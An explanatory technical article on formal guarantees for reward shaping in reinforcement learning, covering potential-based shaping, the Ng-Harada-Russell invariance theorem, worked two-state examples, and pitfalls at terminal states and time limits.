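# Formal guarantees for reward shaping and auxiliary rewards in reinforcement learning

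## What a guarantee about an auxiliary reward claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The reward that defines the task is often hard to learn from. For example, a robot arm that earns a reward only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in place will almost never earn anything at first. Engineers therefore often add a second reward for something easier, such as moving the hand closer to the object. This is usually called reward shaping, a term from behavioural psychology, where trainers reward an animal for getting progressively closer to the behaviour they want.

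An auxiliary reward can do harm because the agent learns to maximise the total reward, and the behaviour with the highest total may do badly at the task. Since the late 1990s, researchers have worked out conditions under which an added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, reduces performance on the task by at most a known amount, or makes learning faster. Proving one of these claims does not prove the others.

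### The decision problem and the added reward

Most of the theory models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition between states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state from a given state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state.

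The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor of the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about a third as much. A discount below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a run goes on forever. Other tasks are divided into episodes, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state, after which the agent receives no further reward.

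The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return of taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as that of every other policy from every starting state. Choosing an action with the highest Q-value under optimal play in each state gives an optimal policy. Actions can tie, so a problem may have several optimal policies, and theoretical results usually refer to the optimal set. The action gap in a state is the difference in Q-value between the best action and the next best.

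Let R be the task reward and F the auxiliary reward. The agent trains on R + F in a decision process with the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount as the original, but its designers judge it on R alone. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) asks when a solution to the altered problem also solves the original one, and when the altered problem is easier to solve. The first question has established answers for particular constructions of F. Results on the second are fewer and more closely tied to particular methods.

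R must stay in the sum R + F. Some training methods replace R with a learned reward, spread a single final reward over the earlier steps, or change how the agent picks its actions without changing the reward. Bahrpeyma distinguishes these methods from shaping proper because theorems about R + F do not apply to them directly, so each needs its own proof.

### The bicycle case

The best-known failure of an auxiliary reward comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their simulated agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal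 and lost nothing on the other half.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, reduces the problem to a row of states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To make the agent hurry, a designer adds 3 to the reward for each move right. A step right now gives 2 and a step left still gives −1, so the agent can step right and then back for a net reward of 1. Without discounting, an agent that keeps doing this eventually collects more reward than it would by going straight to the goal.

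In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some of the well-known "bugs" of this kind to auxiliary rewards where F is not the discounted change in a number attached to each state. Their theorem is the starting point for most later work.

An agent that rides a bicycle in circles may have found the best policy for the reward it received, or it may have got stuck on a mediocre policy before finding a better one. To tell which happened, we need a problem small enough to solve exactly.

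### A two-state example

An example environment has two states, A and B. In A, the agent's only action leads to B and gives no reward. In B, the agent can finish, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or go back to A, which gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

With the task reward alone, the best action in B is to finish, which is worth 1. Going back to A and finishing on the next visit is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, because the same reward arrives two steps later. Going back every time is worth 0. The action gap in B is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

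Suppose the designer thinks of B as progress and pays a bonus of 0.5 for each move from A to B. Starting from A, an agent that finishes at the first opportunity collects 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. An agent that loops forever collects 0.5 now, 0.5 × 0.81 two steps later, and so on, which adds up to

0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63.

Looping is now the optimal policy, and its task return is zero. A perfect learner would loop, and a better learner would start looping sooner, so the learning algorithm does not cause the failure.

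A large enough bonus changes the optimal policy. From B, looping forever with a bonus b is worth 0.9b/0.19, which exceeds the value of 1 from finishing when b is larger than about 0.211. With a bonus of 0.2, looping is worth about 0.947, so finishing is still optimal.

| Policy, starting from A | Task reward only | With a bonus of 0.2 | With a bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish on reaching B | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
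| Go back to A every time | 0 | 1.05 | 2.63 |

### Kinds of guarantee

Bahrpeyma sorts methods into five classes, G1 to G5, by the strongest property established for them. The classes come from a single-author preprint and are not standard terms in the field, but they are a convenient vocabulary. The underlying review followed citations outward from a few founding papers instead of searching systematically, so its counts of methods per class are weak evidence about the wider literature.

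| Class | Content of the claim | What it would mean for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| G1: exact invariance | The policies optimal with the auxiliary reward are exactly those optimal without it. For several agents, the equilibria are the same. | Finishing is the only optimal choice in B, even while the auxiliary reward is in force. |
| G2: recovery in the limit | The auxiliary influence vanishes, or the adaptation converges, and the limiting policy is optimal for the task. | The agent may loop early in training. In the limit it finishes. |
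| G3: another formal result | An approximate, bounded, local or special-case theorem. | The final policy earns a task return of at least 0.8 from A, say, where the best possible is 0.9. |
| G4: selection by measured task return | No theorem. The designer, or an outer optimisation loop, measures performance on the task and adjusts the auxiliary reward accordingly. | The designer trains agents with bonuses of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 and keeps the bonus whose agent does best on the task. |
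| G5: no check | Neither a theorem nor such a selection. The case for the method is mainly experimental. | The designer keeps the bonus of 0.5 because agents learned quickly with it elsewhere. |

The important distinction is between G3, which is proved, and G4, which is not. Selection by task return is still useful, because an agent that loops between A and B scores zero on the task, and a designer who looks at that score will drop the bonus. But the test covers only the agent that the designer trained. For example, a learner might start with every Q-value estimate at zero and always take the action with the highest estimate. If it happens to finish on its first visit to B, its estimate for finishing rises above zero, its estimate for going back stays at zero, and it never tries going back. Its task return from A is 0.9, the maximum, so the designer approves the bonus, even though the bonus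 of 0.5 has made looping optimal. If someone later adds a little random exploration, the learner discovers the loop and its task return collapses.

Above that line, the order of the classes is a less reliable guide to usefulness. A G2 theorem may give no bound on how bad the policy is after a given amount of training, while a G3 theorem may guarantee a task return within one per cent of the best. The G3 theorem could well be more useful for a system that has to stop training next week. G3 also includes both tight bounds for every environment and convergence results for one special case, so the label is little use without the theorem itself.

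A method's class can also change after publication, because Bahrpeyma classifies methods by the claims that currently survive scrutiny rather than their inventors' original claims. A 2015 scheme for turning advice into an auxiliary reward drops from G1 to G5 because later work found its invariance argument to be wrong.

### Questions to put to a claim

A phrase like "preserves optimality" does not specify what stays the same, in which environments, from what point in training, or whether the result concerns the decision problem or the agent learning to solve it.

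A guarantee about an auxiliary reward includes a claim about what stays the same when that reward is added. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that leave various objects computed from it unaltered, and these changes differ from object to object. For example, in a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward at γ = 0.9 raises every Q-value by 10 but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This is harmless to anyone who needs only the best policy, but not to anyone who needs the original Q-values.

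A useful guarantee about optimal policies must ensure that every policy optimal with the auxiliary reward is also optimal for the task. Ensuring only the converse, that the task's optimal policies remain optimal, is not enough. If the bonus in the A–B example is exactly at the threshold, 0.19/0.9, finishing is still optimal, but looping is too, and a learner may settle on either. In the extreme case F = −R, the auxiliary reward cancels the task reward and makes every policy optimal. Policy invariance means that the two sets of optimal policies are equal, so it guarantees both directions.

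Preserving the ordering of all policies is a stronger property than preserving the set of optimal policies. For example, B could have a third action, a poor exit that gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. With a bonus of 0.2, finishing from B is worth 1, looping forever about 0.95, and taking the poor exit 0.5, so finishing is still optimal. On the task reward alone, the poor exit is worth 0.5 and looping is worth 0, so the bonus swaps second and third place. This matters whenever training stops short of the optimum, as it usually does in large problems, because an agent that settles for the second-best option under the bonus gets no task reward.

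With several agents, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so there may be no single best policy to preserve. The corresponding guarantee is that the auxiliary reward leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. These are the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. A game can have both good and bad equilibria, and the guarantee does not determine which one the agents will reach.

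The range of environments a guarantee covers matters because a small change to the environment can make a harmless bonus harmful. In the A–B example, the bonus of 0.2 is harmless, but raising the discount to 0.99 makes looping from B worth almost 10, against 1 for finishing. Keeping the original discount but lowering the reward for finishing from 1 to 0.9 also makes looping better than finishing. Even adding a constant to every reward, which is safe in tasks that never end, fails here. With 0.5 added to each step, finishing from B is worth 1.5 and looping forever is worth 5. Showing that 0.2 is harmless in this one small problem requires knowing the discount, the rewards and how the states connect. A designer who knows all that can often solve the task directly, without shaping.

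A guarantee that covers every environment is therefore much more useful, and much harder to get. Ng and colleagues showed that their form of F provides this guarantee, and that any other addition may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). That qualifier allows other kinds of auxiliary reward, as long as whoever proposes one states and checks the assumptions.

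A theorem about the limit can hold even if the bonus misleads the agent for much of training. Suppose the designer starts with a bonus of 0.5 and cuts it by a tenth after every thousand steps. If one treats the bonus as fixed between cuts, looping stays optimal until the ninth cut, which brings the bonus down to about 0.19. A good learner therefore has reason to loop for the first nine thousand steps and must then unlearn the habit. If the training budget is five thousand steps, the finished agent may still be looping even if the theorem is true. Exact invariance has no such waiting period, provided that its conditions hold throughout training.

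Readers most often overestimate what a theorem proves when they overlook the last distinction, between the decision problem and the learner. An invariance theorem compares the solutions of two decision problems, but it does not guarantee that a particular algorithm will find either solution. Bahrpeyma makes the same reservation about the G1 label, which does not certify that an online rule for estimating the auxiliary reward converges safely or that a deep learning system that reuses stored experience still meets the theorem's conditions.

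Even in this two-state problem, the bonus of 0.2 makes the optimal policy harder to learn without changing it. Finishing in B still has a Q-value of 1, but the value of going back once and finishing on the next visit rises from 0.81 to 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.99. The action gap therefore shrinks from 0.19 to 0.01. A learner whose estimates are off by 0.05 would choose correctly in the original task, but with the bonus it can easily prefer the wrong action.

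## Proving exact invariance with a fixed potential

The bonus for entering B goes wrong because the agent can collect it, leave B at no cost and collect it again. Potential-based shaping makes the agent pay on the way out. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. A move from s to the next state s′ then earns the auxiliary reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Any function of the state can serve as a potential. Designers usually choose a rough measure of progress, such as the negative distance to the goal, so that moving towards the goal adds reward and moving away subtracts it.

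Ng and colleagues proved that if F has this form, the policies optimal for R + F are exactly those optimal for R, whatever the task reward and the transition probabilities. They also proved that the form is necessary for this guarantee. For any other F, there are some transition probabilities and some task reward R for which no policy optimal for R + F is optimal for R. The idea predates its use in machine learning. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes updated in 2025, traces a similar result to a 1975 paper by Porteus, who called it the transformation method.

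The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a potential that stays fixed throughout training. The γ in F must be the discount the agent applies to its return, and the potential of a terminal state must be 0. If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach a terminal state, since otherwise the returns may not be finite.

### Why the auxiliary reward cancels

Take a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The auxiliary rewards contribute this much to its return:

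[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, and so do the two terms in Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and it works for any number of steps: after n steps the total is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends, the first term tends to 0, because γⁿ tends to 0 and Φ is bounded when there are finitely many states. If the run ends, the first term is 0 because the terminal potential is 0. In both cases, the auxiliary rewards add −Φ(s₀) to the return, and the agent cannot change this amount because s₀ is set before it acts.

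Every run that starts in s therefore has a return lower by Φ(s) than it would have on the task reward alone. Averaging over runs gives the same shift in the Q-values:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Here Q′ is the Q-value with the auxiliary reward, and the equation holds for every policy the agent might follow after taking action a. The Q-values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount. This proves sufficiency, because the best action stays the best, tied actions stay tied, and the action gap does not change.

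The argument also proves more than the theorem. If one policy earns 0.3 more than another from some state on the task reward, it earns exactly 0.3 more with shaping, so shaping preserves the ordering of all policies. A policy whose shaped return is 0.01 below the best is also 0.01 below the best on the task reward.

Klassen gives a different proof, which uses the Bellman equation. For the optimal Q-values, this equation is

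Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and take it away again. The result is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem, with Q\* − Φ in the place of the Q-values. With a discount below 1 this equation has only one solution, so Q\* − Φ must be the optimal Q-function of the shaped problem. This argument needs only a single step of the environment, but it covers only optimal play, whereas the telescoping sum covers every policy at once.

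Neither proof uses the values of the transition probabilities. A designer can therefore add potential-based shaping without a model of the environment and still know that the optimal policies are unchanged.

### The two-state example with a potential

In the A–B environment, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ = 0 at the end of the episode, with γ = 0.9 as before. The shaping reward for moving from A to B is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. It is −0.5 for both moves out of B, since both lead to a state with potential 0. The total reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for finishing and −0.5 for going back.

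Starting from A, an agent that finishes at the first opportunity collects 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. An agent that loops collects 0.45 and then loses 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on the way back, so each lap adds 0 and looping forever totals 0. Both totals equal those under the task reward alone, because Φ(A) is 0.

| Policy, starting from A | Task reward only | With a bonus of 0.5 for entering B | With Φ(B) = 0.5 |
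|---|---|---|---|
| Finish on reaching B | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Go back to A every time | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

The action gap in B is also unchanged. Finishing is worth 0.5, and going back once before finishing is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.31, so the gap is still 0.19. The plain bonus of 0.2 shrank it to 0.01.

The size of the potential does not affect these comparisons. With Φ(B) = 500, entering B earns 450 and finishing earns −499, so the discounted return is still 450 − 0.9 × 499 = 0.9. The optimal policy is therefore unchanged, although a learner that has to estimate such large numbers from noisy samples may do badly.

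The problem becomes much easier if Φ is the task's optimal value function, which gives the best achievable return from each state. Then Φ(A) = 0.9 and Φ(B) = 1, so moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, finishing earns 1 − 1 = 0, and going back earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. Every optimal action earns 0 and every mistake immediately earns a negative reward equal in size to the action gap, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will act optimally. Finding this potential requires solving the task first. Klassen concludes that, in practice, a designer should try to approximate the optimal value function.

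### Leaving out the discount

When γ is 1, the auxiliary rewards around any closed loop of states add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing from them by going round. The lecture slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) use this as the intuition for the theorem. The guarantee does not hold for the simpler formula F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) if the agent still discounts its return, although the loop argument makes that formula look safe and Parr remarks that people sometimes skip the discount in practice.

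Let Φ(B) = 3 in the A–B environment, with the other potentials at 0. Without the γ, entering B adds a reward of 3 and leaving it adds −3. The −3 arrives one step later, so it is discounted to −2.7. Each lap is therefore worth 0.3, and looping forever is worth 0.3 / 0.19 ≈ 1.58. Finishing at the first opportunity is worth only 3 + 0.9 × (1 − 3) = 1.2, so looping becomes the optimal policy.

A rearrangement gives the exact size of the error:

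Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracketed term is correct potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The remaining term is a bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) for entering s′. With γ = 0.9, looping becomes optimal when the bonus for entering B exceeds about 0.211, which corresponds to Φ(B) of about 2.11. Setting Φ(B) = 3 gives a bonus of 0.3, so looping is optimal. With Φ(B) = 0.5, the bonus is only 0.05 and does no harm here, so a designer who tests the code with small potentials could easily miss the mistake.

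A discount closer to 1 does not help much, because it makes the stray bonus smaller but also gives later laps more weight. At γ = 0.99 the threshold for Φ(B) is about 2.01, slightly lower than before.

The loop intuition can also make correct code look wrong. Suppose Φ(A) and Φ(B) are both −1. With the correct formula, each move between A and B earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1, so an agent that loops forever collects a total of 1. In a training log, this would look like the bicycle problem. But an agent that finishes collects 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 1.9, which is 0.9 more than looping, exactly as in the original task. In a discounted problem, a loop with a positive shaping reward is harmless as long as the alternatives gain just as much from the shaping.

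### Why no other form is safe everywhere

The necessity half of the theorem has a short proof for tasks with a terminal state e. Given any F that is not potential-based, we construct a small environment in which adding F changes the optimal policy.

Suppose first that F gives a reward larger by d > 0 for action a than for action b when both lead from state s to the same next state s′. We can then build an environment in which both actions lead from s to s′ with certainty and the task reward is d/2 higher for b. Action b is better by d/2 under the task reward alone, but a is better by d/2 once F is added, so no policy can be optimal both with and without F.

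Now suppose that F depends only on the two states. If F did have the potential-based form, a move from s straight to e would earn −Φ(s), because the terminal potential is 0. The only candidate for the potential is therefore Φ(s) = −F(s, e). Since F does not have the form, this candidate must fail for some pair of states x and y, which means that

Δ = F(x, y) + γF(y, e) − F(x, e)

is not zero. This Δ is the additional auxiliary return that an agent gets by travelling from x to e through y instead of directly. Build an environment in which x offers exactly these two routes, and let the task reward pay Δ/2 for the direct route and nothing for anything else.

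If Δ is positive, the direct route is better for the task by Δ/2. Adding F raises the detour's return by Δ relative to the direct route, so the detour becomes better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the detour is better for the task and the direct route is better with F. In either case, no policy is optimal both with and without F. When x and y are the same state, the detour is a loop that the agent can repeat, and the same reward works for any discount below 1. A similar construction covers tasks that never end.

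The construction proves that a bonus that is not potential-based changes the optimal policy in some environment, but not necessarily in the original one. The plain bonus of 0.2 for entering B is not potential-based, since Δ is 0.2 with A as x and B as y. The construction gives an environment in which exiting from A earns a reward of 0.1 and exiting from B earns nothing. The agent should exit from A at once, but the bonus makes it go to B. In the original environment, A has no exit and finishing from B earns a reward of 1, so finishing remains optimal with the same bonus.

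The theorem starts from a given F and establishes that F fails in some environment, but not that it fails in an environment chosen in advance. An engineer whose auxiliary reward lacks the potential-based form therefore knows that it is unsafe in some environment, but still has to check the one in question. The proof also does not establish how common the bad environments are, or how much task return the agent loses in them.

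The proof also assumes that transitions can be chosen freely, because it needs a direct route from x to the end. A robot that moves in small steps has no such route to a goal across the room. If the designer cares only about environments like this, the 1999 proof does not establish that potentials are the only safe choice. *Reward Shaping* notes this assumption, and Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, prove a similar converse under weaker assumptions about the transitions. They treat the environment as a graph of states and show that potential-based shaping is the gradient of Φ on that graph. This resembles gravity, where the work done in moving an object between two points depends on their heights and not on the path.

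### Changes that are safe in a known environment

A designer who knows the environment can change the reward in more ways without changing which policies are optimal. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes to a reward function preserve its optimal policies when the transition probabilities and the discount are fixed, and identify several useful families of these changes.

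The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. All returns scale by that constant, so the ordering of policies stays the same in every environment. This is consistent with the necessity theorem, which applies to an F fixed before the task reward is chosen. Doubling the reward is the same as adding F = R, which is usually not potential-based, but this F changes whenever the task reward changes.

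All rewards have to be scaled by the same factor, because a change that preserves the order of individual rewards can still reverse the order of plans. Suppose one action earns 1 immediately and another earns 0.6 now and 0.6 on the next step. At γ = 0.9, the second is worth 1.14 and is the better choice. Squaring all the rewards leaves the first worth 1 but reduces the second to 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.36 ≈ 0.68, so the first becomes the better choice.

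When an action's outcome is random, redistribution over next states changes the reward for each possible outcome but keeps the average for each state and action. For example, an action might lead to state X or state Y with equal probability and give a reward of 1 in either case. Changing the rewards to 101 for X and −99 for Y leaves the average at 1. Skalse and colleagues show that such redistributions preserve the Q-values of every policy exactly, and that no other change to the reward does.

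This guarantee requires the correct probabilities. If the designer calculates them in a simulator and the real chance of X is 0.6, the action's average reward is 0.6 × 101 − 0.4 × 99 = 21 instead of 1. If the chance is 0.4, the average is −19. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities of two environments differ, a redistribution that is harmless in the first can produce any average rewards in the second. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because the telescoping sum holds for each run, regardless of its probability.

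The largest family contains every change that keeps the optimal actions the same in one known environment. Skalse and colleagues give a test for membership. A new reward R₂ belongs to the family if the designer can find a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal for the original task. The inequality, together with the equality for at least one action in each state, amounts to the Bellman equation for the new reward. Ψ is therefore the best achievable return under R₂, and the actions that reach equality are the ones that are optimal under R₂.

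The bonus of 0.2 in the A–B environment passes the test with Ψ(A) = 1.1, Ψ(B) = 1 and Ψ = 0 at the end. The only action in A gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, which equals Ψ(A). Finishing from B gives 1, which equals Ψ(B), and going back gives 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, which is less than Ψ(B). No such values exist for the bonus of 0.5. Equality for finishing and for the move out of A would force Ψ(B) = 1 and Ψ(A) = 1.4, but then going back would give 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, which exceeds Ψ(B).

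The designer must already know which actions are optimal to apply the test, so it helps little in designing a reward for an unsolved task. It is more useful for checking an auxiliary reward on a small version of the task that the designer can solve exactly. Passing the test shows only that the auxiliary reward preserves the optimal actions, and the reward may still change the ordering of the other policies.

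Some learners do not aim for a strictly optimal policy. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, with higher probabilities for actions with higher Q-values. Scaling the rewards changes these probabilities because it changes the differences between Q-values. The policy's temperature controls how strongly those differences affect the probabilities. In state B, where the gap is 0.19, a softmax policy based on the optimal Q-values and a standard temperature would finish with probability 0.55 and go back with probability 0.45. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would raise the probability of finishing to 0.87. A potential would leave it at 0.55, since subtracting the same Φ(B) from both Q-values does not change the gap.

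| Change to the reward | Effect on Q-values | Effect on softmax policies | Where it preserves the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Lowers each one by Φ(s) | None | In every environment, for the same discount |
| Positive scaling | Multiplies each one by the constant | Makes them more or less decisive | In every environment |
| Redistribution over next states | None | None | Where the average rewards stay the same |
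| Any change that passes the Ψ test | Can change them in other ways | Can change them | In the environment of the test |

### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

Everything so far concerns the decision problem. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a result about the learner. It covers algorithms that keep a table with an estimated Q-value for each state and action and correct one entry after each step. The best-known is Q-learning. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it computes the error

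r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and adds a fraction of it to the entry for s and a.

Suppose two such learners go through the same experience. The first starts with all its estimates at zero and receives the shaping reward in addition to the task reward. The second receives only the task reward, but starts with every estimate for state s at Φ(s). At the first step, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's error. The second learner's error contains the same two terms because its estimates start higher by Φ(s′) for s′ and by Φ(s) for s. The errors are equal, so both learners make the same correction, and their estimates still differ by exactly Φ afterwards. The same argument applies to every later step.

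Suppose both learners correct half of each error in the A–B environment with Φ(B) = 0.5. On the move from A to B, both have an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the first from the shaping reward and the second from its optimistic estimates for B, so both raise their estimate for A to 0.225. When they finish, the first receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and raises its estimate for finishing from 0 to 0.25. The second receives 1, which is 0.5 above its estimate, and raises that estimate from 0.5 to 0.75. In both tables, the estimate for finishing is now 0.25 higher than the estimate for going back.

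The two learners also behave alike if their rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between Q-values within a state. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based. They include the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest Q-value; the ε-greedy rule, which sometimes picks a random action instead; and the softmax rule. A rule that chose actions with probability proportional to their Q-values would break the equivalence, because adding 0.5 to every value would change the proportions.

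The proof is for Q-learning, but Wiewiora states that the result extends to other temporal-difference methods, which also correct an estimate by comparing it with a later one. One of these is Sarsa, which uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next instead of the maximum over all actions. The result also extends to versions with eligibility traces, which pass each correction back to recently visited states.

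Better starting estimates could give such a learner every benefit of potential-based shaping. The potential is a guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually overwrites it. The guess raises or lowers the estimates for all actions in a state equally, so it creates no preference among them until the learner has tried one and seen where it leads. Wiewiora therefore recommends that, when the states are discrete, designers put the potential into the table and leave the rewards alone. This also avoids the missing-γ error, because the designer does not have to write a formula for F.

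The equivalence also explains how a potential can slow learning even though it cannot change the optimum. In a task where the agent has to reach a goal, initial estimates below the true values can severely delay learning, because the agent tends to repeat an action that turns out better than its estimate instead of trying the alternatives. Wiewiora cites Koenig and Simmons (1996) on how long such agents take to reach the goal for the first time. With pessimistic estimates, that time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic estimates in a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially. Setting the potential too low across the state space can therefore make an easy search impractically long without violating any condition of the invariance theorem.

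The case for changing the reward is stronger when the states are continuous and the learner has no table of Q-values to fill in. A designer can use any function of the state as a potential, even one that the learner's Q-value approximation cannot represent. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may help such a learner, but leaves the analysis to future work.

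## Checking episode ends, horizons, observations and other agents

Exact invariance depends on the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which the shaping rewards leave in the return after n steps. In an endless discounted task with a bounded potential, this term goes to zero as n grows. In other settings, the designer has to remove it or prove that it cannot affect the choice between policies.

### Terminal states

Take the A–B environment with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 0.5 again, but suppose that the end of the episode has a potential of −2. This can happen by accident, for example when a neural network computes the potential and outputs some number for every state, including the last. Finishing from B is now worth

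1 + 0.9 × (−2) − 0.5 = −1.3.

Going back to A every time is worth −0.5, so the optimal agent never finishes. Finishing after one extra lap is worth about −1.15, so even an agent that eventually finishes does better by delaying.

Theorists often model the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives no task reward. If the agent kept receiving shaping rewards there, it would get 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 per step, for a discounted total of 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. Discounted one more step back to B, that total is worth 1.8, which would raise the value of finishing from −1.3 to 0.5. Finishing would then be worth 1 more than looping, as in the original task. But training software stops the episode at the terminal state, so the agent never receives these rewards. If the terminal potential is 0, they are all 0, so stopping the episode does no harm.

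Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a terminal potential of 0 guarantees invariance in tasks with any number of terminal states. In his counterexample with nonzero terminal potentials, one terminal state gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no task reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the agent chooses between them from a state with potential 0, the total rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so it picks the one with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

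Giving no shaping reward on the final transition does not fix the problem, as Grześ shows in the 2017 paper, although he had proposed it in his doctoral thesis. The sum of shaping rewards then stops one step earlier and leaves a multiple of the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on the agent's choices. Suppose Φ(B) = −2 and the other potentials are 0. With no shaping reward for the last move, finishing from B is worth 1, less than the 2 from looping forever. The correct formula adds 0 − (−2) = 2 to the reward for finishing, which brings its value to 3.

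The terminal condition also explains why adding a constant to every reward is safe in endless tasks but not in episodic ones. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant c is the shaping reward from a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. Adding 0.5 at γ = 0.9 therefore corresponds to a potential of −5 in every state, including the terminal one. To make the change safe, the designer has to set the terminal potential to 0, which raises the extra reward for finishing from 0.5 to 5. Finishing from B is then worth 6 and looping 5, which restores the original difference of 1.

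### Time limits

Training runs often stop after a fixed number of steps T. The shaping rewards then leave the term γᵀΦ(s_T) in the return, which the agent can increase by being in a high-potential state at step T.

Suppose Φ(B) = 2, the other potentials are 0, and each run starts in A and lasts at most three steps. An agent that finishes as soon as it can collects 0.9. An agent that goes back from B to A once is in B again when the run stops, and collects 0.9³ × 2 ≈ 1.46 without finishing the task. Grześ fixes this by counting the potential as 0 in whichever state the run stops, for that visit only. The last move into B then earns nothing, and the agent that goes back collects 0 in total. Müller and Kudenko give the same rule for runs that a time limit cuts short.

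Whether this rule is right depends on what the time limit means. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish limits that are part of the task from limits used only for training. A football match ends after 90 minutes, so a good policy takes the clock into account. A walking robot should be able to walk indefinitely, and engineers reset its simulator every thousand time steps only to give it more varied experience.

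If the time limit is part of the task, the state includes the time remaining, and the agent needs to observe it. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can wait for a reward of 0 or jump once into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and -1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump on the last step, but an agent that cannot observe the time remaining cannot learn to do this.

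If the time limit is only a training device, the learner should not assign the last state a value of zero. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping there, which means using the learner's own estimate of the future return in place of the rewards that the cut-off removed. They trained a simulated one-legged robot in 200-step episodes, and with bootstrapping it learned to hop for at least a million steps. Those experiments did not involve shaping. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true ends, as standard for learners that reuse old experience.

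Bootstrapping changes what the potential should be at the cut-off. The shaped value of a state is its task value minus its potential, so a bootstrapped estimate already contains −Φ(s_T). This cancels the +Φ(s_T) in the last shaping reward, but only if the designer has left it there. Take Φ(B) = 2 again and suppose a run stops on arrival in B. The task value of B is 1, so a well-trained learner estimates its shaped value as −1. The last step then gives these values for A:

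| Learner's treatment of the cut-off | Φ(B) kept at 2 | Φ(B) set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| As a true end | 1.8 | 0 |
| By bootstrapping | 0.9 | −0.9 |

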